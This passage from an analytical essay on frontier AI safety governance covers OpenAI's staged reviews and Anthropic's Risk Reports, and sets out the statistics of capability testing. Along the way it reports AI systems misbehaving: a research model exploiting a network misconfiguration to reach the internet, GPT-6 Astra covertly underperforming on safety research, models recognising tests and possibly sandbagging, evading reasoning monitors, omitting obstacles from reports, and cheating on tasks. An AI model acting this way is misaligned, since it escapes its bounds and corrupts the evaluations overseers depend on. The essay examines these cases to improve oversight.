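After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release and put its largest planned run on hold. On 7 August it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then its existing framework no longer seemed adequate to the company, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

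OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out the resulting process. A model passes through three stages, and it needs a safety review to move to the next:

- research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in sandboxes without live internet access
- internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work
- external deployment, where it reaches people and organisations outside the company

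The evidence that matters differs by stage. During training, OpenAI doesn't yet know whether it can trust the model to behave, so it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Later, when the model has wider access, the case for safety depends more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Under this process, Aldermoor would review Heron 2 before its staff started using it in month 12, and again before month 14.

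This timing is better than a single review before release, but it still leaves long stretches between reviews, and a model can become more capable in the middle of a training run. OpenAI covers those stretches with monitoring instead of further assessments. According to Help Net Security, software inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

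OpenAI soon needed it when, on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration mistake in the network's address system and got limited access to the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

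The weak point is accountability. OpenAI writes that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. Outsiders can see that Astra was late, but they can't easily tell whether a stage review delayed it or what result would have stopped it.

### From evaluation intervals to Risk Reports at Anthropic

Anthropic has changed its timetable more than once, and each change responded to a problem with the previous one.

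In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. The delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, but some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That explanation is plausible, even though the company relaxed the rule after breaking it. Because people will rely on the results, running a poor test on time can be worse than taking a few more weeks to run a good one.

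Under the next versions of the policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was much more capable than the last one tested or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still tied these assessments to a firm promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

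The tests then became less useful for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had therefore promised a written argument about sabotage risk for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It had already tried this format in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which used evidence mostly from one closely studied model, Claude Opus 4, but ended with conditions under which the same argument would cover a later model.

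Version 3 of the policy took effect two weeks later and made such reports company-wide. The details below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in effect since 8 July.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and covers every model that was publicly deployed on that date. It also covers internal models if Anthropic has determined that they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Any internal model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

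For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. It also gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If it started using an important model internally between two reports, it must review whether that decision still looks reasonable.

Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, and it then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

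Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the main argument about misalignment concerns Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. All the other models share a section headed "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2", which starts on page 75 and ends by page 76.

A page may be enough for dangers that depend on ability, since an older, weaker model is very unlikely to be better at building a weapon than a newer, stronger one. A page seems too short for misalignment, because a weaker model can behave worse, as Sonnet 5.5 did in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

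Covering Model 2 in the report is a clear improvement over assessing models at release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release the model externally, so it might never have had a system card. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

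### How long a model can wait for a Risk Report

The August report, published on the 14th, had a coverage date of 15 July. Under the policy, the next report could appear as late as 14 February 2027, so a model released on 16 July 2026 could go 213 days, or about seven months, before a Risk Report had to cover it. Those seven months are the six between publications plus the one between the coverage date and publication.

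*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in this gap, after the coverage date. Mowshowitz comments that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while ago. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within three months of the August report, which supports his point.

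The public got some information before the seven months were up, because Anthropic publishes a system card with each release. Anthropic uses these cards partly to amend the latest Risk Report. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, includes sections on how the model affects that report's analysis of biological risk and AI research. This avoids repeating a long argument for every model, but anyone who wants the full case for a new model has to read both documents, and an error in the Risk Report affects every card that builds on it.

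The rule for separate analyses also has a possible loophole. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, and an analysis in a system card counts. Suppose Aldermoor adopted the same rule, treated an improvement of 20% as significant, and released six models in a row, each 8% better than the last and each with its risks analysed in its system card. None would need a separate analysis, but the sixth would be 59% better than the model Aldermoor started from (1.08^6 ≈ 1.59). A report at fixed intervals solves this if it compares the newest model with the one in the previous Risk Report, not just with its immediate predecessor.

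Internal models are harder for outsiders to track. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. By November, the best internal model was again ahead of the best public one. Mowshowitz writes that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research referred to an internal "Model 4", while the newly released Mythos 5.2 was a variant of Model 3.

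### Objections to the new policy

METR reviewed the first Risk Report's section on automated research and development and concluded, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was Anthropic's survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the level of risk. METR also noted that the report's claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had presented the February report as an evaluation of its AI systems together, but by the time of the updated review it had a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, to which the report's argument didn't apply.

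Other critics care more about what version 3 removed. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company gave up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance contains nothing binding about internal deployment.

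Anthropic defends this by arguing that no single developer controls the total risk. It says that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept some conditional promises, such as delaying development if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

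This argument is about commitments, not schedules. Anthropic could publish a company-wide report every six months and still promise to stop at a fixed limit. Because both changes arrived in the same document, it is easy to credit the reports with the flexibility or blame them for the lost promise. On timing alone, the new system looks like an improvement, mainly because it covers unreleased models and makes the company revisit earlier decisions. It is less clear how much the reports can restrain Anthropic. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy automatically requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and also has significant redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the choice of reviewers, can request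 a review of any other report, but that review may be private.

### Regulating the company

If one report can cover all of a company's models, a law might do the same. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made this case for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025. They proposed that the strictest rules should apply to a company because of what kind of company it is, judged for example by its yearly spending on AI research and development, and not because one of its models crosses a computing threshold. (Ball has since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures.)

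One of their reasons is that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to a model's capability, because so much improvement now comes from later training and from compute used when the model runs. Another is that many dangers come from how a company works. Its security, its handling of unreleased models and its use of AI in research affect every model it builds, and a regulator who looks at one model at a time may never ask about them.

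Events in 2026 support the second reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that the August Risk Report disclosed. For eleven months, contractors exchanged messages with Anthropic's models without the filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. Even a good test of the filters on a released model wouldn't have revealed this, because the filters weren't running in the contractors' system. The lapse is a fact about the company, so a company-wide report is a natural place to disclose it. Still, eleven months is a long time for such a gap to last.

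A spending threshold would miss a company that spends little but fine-tunes an open model into something dangerous or distils a stronger model's abilities into its own. It would also cover a rich company whose models are harmless. A regulator could reduce the first problem by also keeping some rules that apply to models, and SB 53 already combines the two approaches. Its fullest duties apply to companies that have both a very large model and high revenue, and some of those duties, such as publishing a safety framework, concern the company as a whole.

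Company-level rules also can't replace the decision about a particular release. Excellent security and a careful safety team at Aldermoor would be some evidence about Heron 2, but they wouldn't show whether Heron 2 can help a novice make a pathogen.

### Twenty acceptable models

The best argument for looking at all of a company's models together is arithmetical. Suppose a company has twenty models in use, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a disaster. Suppose too that 0.5% is the most that the company considers acceptable, so every model passes. The chance of at least one disaster in a year depends on how the failures are related:

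| How the models fail | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5% |
| Partly together: 0.3% from a shared cause, 0.2% from each model's own | 1 − (0.997 × 0.998^20) ≈ 4.2% |
| All together | 0.5% |

Assessing each model separately gives the same result in all three rows. To tell which row applies, the assessor has to know what the models share, such as an ancestor or a set of filters.

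The expected number of failures is the same in every row, at 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. If all the models fail together, the company has a 1 in 200 chance each year of twenty failures at once, which could be much harder to contain than one. If they fail independently, the company can keep the chance of at least one failure at 0.5% only by holding each model to about 0.025%, and no current test could distinguish a model at that level from one at 0.5%.

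Adding up the risks in this way would sometimes exaggerate the danger. In the earlier example, ten groups a year attempted a biological attack. A second model wouldn't create ten more groups, but it would give the same groups another chance to get past a company's safeguards. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one model. With Heron 2 alone, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.014 a year. With twenty equally capable models whose safeguards fail independently, a group that tries them all has an 88% chance of getting help from at least one, and the expected number rises to about 0.045, close to the 0.05 for a single model with no safeguards. If the same trick works on every model or on none, the expected number stays at 0.014.

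The twenty models could come from different companies, so even a perfect company-wide report would miss part of this risk. But a company can add up the risks of its own models. Anthropic's policy requires an overall risk assessment as well as one for each threat, but it doesn't specify how to combine the risks of different models or set a limit on the total.

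## Testing one model on its own evidence

The accuracy of a total for all of a company's models depends on the accuracy of the estimate for each one. In a standalone assessment, the assessor describes a dangerous task that a model might help someone do, then tests whether the model can help with it and whether the safeguards would prevent that. The steps are much the same for biological weapons and for hacking, the risk that led Aldermoor to put a filter on Heron 2.

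### From a scenario to a threshold

Aldermoor starts with a scenario in which a criminal group of ordinary skill tries to take over a hospital's well-defended computer network. The group has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, and spread through the network before anyone notices. Security specialists then tell Aldermoor which of these steps such groups usually fail at.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers, describes two ways to test a model against a scenario like this. In a bottleneck assessment, testers measure only the skills experts think attackers need but lack. In a threat simulation, they run a large part of the scenario from start to finish, for instance by having novices attempt a safe version of it with and without the model. The bottleneck assessment is cheaper, but it works only if the experts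 chose the right bottleneck, since a model that can't do the hardest step might still suggest a way around it. A simulation doesn't depend on that choice, but it takes longer and needs enough participants to detect a real effect.

Next, Aldermoor needs a threshold specific enough to test. OpenAI puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. These conditions are clear about the human's role, but "many" and "hardened" leave a lot to judgement. Aldermoor therefore decides that Heron 2 crosses the threshold if it takes over a simulated, well-defended network without human help in at least 10% of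 attempts.

### Getting the model's best performance

Heron 2 could fail a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it poor tools. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a standard for preventing failures caused by poor testing in the full assessment before release. Signatories must match the effort of likely attackers and minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. They can vary the model's prompts, its tools and the computing it uses for each answer, or train it further.

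Under the appendix, testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity and written reasoning. They need enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can spot software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. For most risks and methods, the European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate to design, run and analyse the tests.

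Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. If the search fails, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories can't store or analyse the outside evaluators' prompts and results without permission, which makes it harder to tailor a model to the tests.

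Outside testers may get less time than this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent biology assessment of OpenAI's newest flagship that took 15 weekdays. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It had already run many of the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, so it may not have needed 20 weekdays, but OpenAI supplied updated versions of the new model only a week before the final report.

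### With the safeguards off and on

SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same weights but had different safeguards. The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on a test of whether a model can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request on that test.

With the filters off, one version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, even though its own trained refusals were supposedly still in place. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which reduced the direct danger but could still have taught the user a method. The refusals matter as a second layer of protection because an attacker might trick the filters, and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a new version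 that refused every request with the filters off.

SecureBio would have found nothing wrong if it had tested only the production version, and testing only the unguarded version would have measured the danger without revealing the gap between the two. Aldermoor should therefore run its hacking tests on the unfiltered Heron 2, have testers attack the filter on the public version, and check what the model refuses when the filter is off.

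A safeguard's score also depends on how testers combine their results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from public benchmarks, rewording each request and placing it in simulated working situations. When they counted each model's worst response to an item instead of the average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. The worst response is often the relevant one, since an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until something works. But the lowest of several noisy scores can't exceed their average, so some of the drop is automatic. In a blind check, only 83% of sampled rewordings kept the original harm.

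### The margin and the decision

Attackers will have more time with Heron 2 than its testers did, and someone may build better tools for it after release. Aldermoor therefore leaves a safety margin. It will treat Heron 2 as over the 10% threshold unless the tests show that the success rate is below 5%.

A margin requires the developer to show that a model falls short of the danger, whereas without one the developer can release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry even though it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

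OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in August, when it judged from expert assessments and a few days of test results that Astra might be Critical (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It locked the model down (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, it released GPT-6 Astra widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach Critical and says it has much stronger protections against harmful hacking as a result.

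Aldermoor should settle its decision rule before the results arrive. If the tests put Heron 2 below 5%, Aldermoor releases it to the public with the ordinary filter. Otherwise, only vetted security firms get it until Aldermoor has a stronger filter that testers have tried and failed to break.

### What sixty failures can rule out

Suppose Heron 2 makes 60 attempts on the simulated network, unfiltered, and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

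(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Heron 2 passes because 4.9% is just below Aldermoor's 5% line. One success in the 60 would have raised the limit to about 7.7%, and Heron 2 would have failed.

But real attackers can try more than once. At a success rate of 4.9%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%. That isn't a forecast, since Heron 2's true rate may be zero. It means that 60 failures cannot exclude a model that would probably succeed for a group willing to try 20 times. The number of failures needed for real reassurance is much larger:

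| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 98% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the 15 hardest hacking challenges in the tests of GPT-6.2 went unsolved, and that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target. If we treat the challenges as 15 independent attempts on similar targets, the result fits the table's top row. It is a poor basis for concluding that the model can't carry out such an attack, and OpenAI didn't claim that it can't.

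The same caution applies to tests of behaviour. OpenAI tested whether models facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. That is a big improvement, but zero failures in 60 cases would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

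All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose Aldermoor made ten attempts on each of six networks, and Heron 2 can break into a given network either every time or never. Aldermoor then has six results, not 60, and the upper limit on the share of networks that Heron 2 can break into is 39%. The calculation also assumes that the simulated networks resemble real ones.

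Testers also have to agree on what counts as success. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 11.3 hours if METR counted rule-breaking runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considered neither figure robust. An attacker wouldn't care that a model broke the rules, but a model that passed by finding the test's answers couldn't do the same in a real attack.

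Weak elicitation is a bigger problem than any of this, because the arithmetic applies only to the setup that the testers used. Suppose Heron 2 succeeds 0.5% of the time with Aldermoor's tools, and 20% of the time with tools that a skilled attacker builds later. Aldermoor has a 74% chance of seeing 60 straight failures (0.995^60 ≈ 0.74). It would then report an upper limit of 4.9%, which is correct for its own tools but only about a quarter of the attacker's success rate. The attacker would have a 99% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. Running 6,000 more attempts with the same tools would only measure the 0.5% rate more precisely.

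Small changes in a test can affect how well a model performs. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. A tester who used only the safety framing would have underestimated the model, with no error message to signal the problem.

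### Reading the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, the flagship Astra and the cheaper Sol. For each risk, OpenAI separates the tests behind a threshold decision from "additional informational assessments". This is good practice, because readers can see which results were meant to affect the decision. The main conclusions about Astra have two different foundations:

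| Conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | Its own results, against a fixed threshold |
| High in biology and chemistry | Its own results, against a fixed threshold |
| High in AI self-improvement | Its own results, against a fixed threshold |
| Behaves about as well in most alignment tests | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra |
| Leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra |
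| Resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra |
| Shows more signs of recognising tests | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra |
| Evades monitors of its reasoning better in some tests | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra |

A reader can understand the threshold decisions without knowing about GPT-6 Astra. For self-improvement, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the tasks: diagnosing failed research experiments, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, training a small language model faster, improving an existing model on a fixed budget, and competing at machine learning problems. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that Sol does not.

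The alignment conclusions are different because OpenAI has no fixed limit for them. Nobody has settled how often a model may leave an obstacle out of a report before it becomes unsafe, so OpenAI reports whether the new model does it more often than the old one. If GPT-6 Astra had a serious fault, a successor with the same fault would look fine in this comparison. Mowshowitz goes further. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he argues that a similar score means developers are losing ground. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, but it is hard to refute with the scores alone.

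GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, in September, so only comparisons between models can show how much further GPT-6.2 has gone. The available results conflict. On recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, V8, GPT-6.2 ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. But Mowshowitz notes that results from the security firm Irregular showed no improvement. He suggests that OpenAI might need another level above Critical.

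### Reasons to judge each model separately

A judgement about one model can change what happens to it. The August results for Astra led OpenAI to restrict it within days. OpenAI also accepted a tradeoff after the GPT-6.2 results. Infobae reports that stricter default limits made both new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI couldn't have worked out which product to restrict, or by how much, from a finding that the industry's models are getting better at hacking.

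Testing a model on its own evidence also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Under the European Commission's Code, a company's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. If Aldermoor has published a 10% threshold, a 5% action line and the name of the executive who approves releases, an outsider who finds Heron 2 succeeding in a third of attempts knows who made the mistake and which claim was wrong. If Aldermoor had said only that Heron 2 was "in line with previous models", people could argue over which models and measurements it meant.

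A standalone assessment also doesn't assume that a new model resembles the last one. Earlier pre-release models from OpenAI had refused every request on SecureBio's test with filters off, so an assessor who relied on that record would not have expected the refusal gap in GPT-6.2 Astra. Similarly, OpenAI found no sign in GPT-5.6 Sol of the underperformance on safety research that later appeared in GPT-6 Astra.

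Finally, an assessor who judges each model afresh against a fixed limit is less likely to miss a slow decline. Anthropic presents much of its alignment case for Mythos 5.2 as an update to the case for earlier models. Mowshowitz likes the format but fears that a company could dismiss each small change until the argument is no longer credible. A fixed limit helps only if it is definite, and he complained that Anthropic's biology threshold had no stated number.

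### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Mowshowitz considers ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's hacking tests, essentially saturated by Mythos 5.2. Saturation makes it hard to rule out a danger, because a model that fails an easy test probably can't do harder tasks, but one that passes could be anywhere from slightly competent to extremely dangerous.

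Well before models get full marks on a test, it can stop being useful as evidence that they know less than specialists. According to SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the expert baseline was 21.6%. The test can't support a claim that Astra knows less than a specialist, but it still has plenty of room to track improvement.

The usual response is to build harder tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends replacing benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models, and moving to a threat simulation when experts can't identify a remaining bottleneck. OpenAI's browser test is a fair example of a replacement. It used flaws that only became public between June and August 2026, which limits how much the model could have learned about them in training.

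Anthropic relies heavily on trials with people. In its biology trials for Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 of 16 working on a rare-earth problem, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic still placed the model below its second biology threshold, largely because the model showed poor judgement. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas.

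That evidence is more realistic than a quiz, but it has problems. In an outside review of the same decision for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of the case depended on the model's failures in exercises with expert and non-expert users. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold dated from May. Human trials are slow and involve few people, and graders have to judge qualities like feasibility. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. His doubt seems reasonable, since one round of training or better tools might remove a weakness in judgement.

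### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem in February 2026. Its policy at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

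Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it had found this judgement increasingly hard and subjective. A junior researcher's job isn't a fixed list of tasks, so a model can pass nearly every test and still be unable to do the job, or fail several and be able to do it with some help.

Weak elicitation also reduced Anthropic's confidence in the result of one test of whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions to escape notice, and the company had no alternative test. In his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz supported the release but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

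The sabotage risk report that Anthropic had promised for such models gave the public much of what the company would have had to provide if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a good response to an uncertain result, because Anthropic didn't have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold before writing the report.

The difficulty returned with Mythos 5.2. By then the relevant threshold was a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and Anthropic again judged that the model hadn't reached it. Mowshowitz objected that one estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could confidently rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an update to its S-1, a filing for a share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of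 progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Even a good standalone test is poorly suited to a threshold defined by the pace of a whole company's research.

### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Testers have increasing reason to doubt this. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer or openly identified the test about 13% of the time in one set of scenarios, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

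Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report went further. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the report's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and may understand how people monitor them. A model could then "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. It might do so because someone told it to, or because a low score would make its release more likely or reduce the monitoring it faced.

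In November, OpenAI's system card reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI's own tests suggested the new model had made little progress, and SecureBio found gains on some benchmarks and losses on others, but Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. That is possible, but differences between the tests could also produce this pattern without any sandbagging, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

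Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag regularly without ever mentioning it. That argument has since been weakened by GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research. In most of the sessions where it underperformed, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

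The cause may be innocent. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model finds such tasks sketchy but avoids refusing them openly. This explanation is still worrying for an assessor, because a test of how much a model can help with weapons looks at least as sketchy as safety research. A well-meaning model could score below its true ability on it for the same reason.

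Developers have several responses to the problem of models recognising tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models when researchers suppressed the signals of this recognition, so recognising tests explained only part of its good behaviour. The company now builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. Kumari reports that it also plans to maintain arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring after deployment. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security also lists monitoring during training, external testing and interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings.

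OpenAI uses "deployment simulation", in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new one respond instead. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. Such a test should be harder for the model to recognise, because the requests came from people doing real work.

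These replies help, and using several methods is better than relying on one. But monitoring after deployment comes too late to inform the original release decision, and the simulation needs conversations that people have already had with an older model.

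## Relying on comparison with an earlier or rival model

A developer can avoid some of this testing by arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already accepted, as Anthropic did in part when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5.

The argument works only if the older model, called the *reference model*, really was acceptable and the new one is no more dangerous.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

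Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code gives the most detailed rules for this argument. Signatories apply them to each risk separately, so a model may meet them for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

To serve as a "safe reference model" for a risk, a model must meet these requirements:

- It went on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the full process of assessing and reducing risk with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received its report.
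- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with a signatory's own models. With anyone else's, it does so only if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three checks:

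- **Scenarios.** The signatory has looked for ways the new model could cause this kind of harm and foresees none that differ materially from the reference's.
- **Scores.** On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference. The signatory may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
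- **Other differences.** The signatory knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is.

The signatory must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference.

If a model qualifies, the signatory doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the model's report. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also doesn't have to update the report every six months. OpenAI already lists this last exemption in its Frontier Governance Framework.

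The signatory still has to identify the risks, run its own tests, decide whether the risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison. The shortcut therefore saves the company less work than one might expect, and most of what it removes is outside scrutiny. Outside scrutiny seems the wrong thing to remove, because outsiders are most likely to notice that a developer chose flattering benchmarks or overlooked a difference between the models. The AI Office can question the justification, but it may have no independent test results to check it against.

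If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. A developer could retire a model before that deadline for testing it properly, because successors can arrive sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The wait can be shorter after a serious incident involving a reference model, because another part of the Code then requires signatories to update the reports of the models that rely on it within a reasonable time.

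### A large, a medium and a small model

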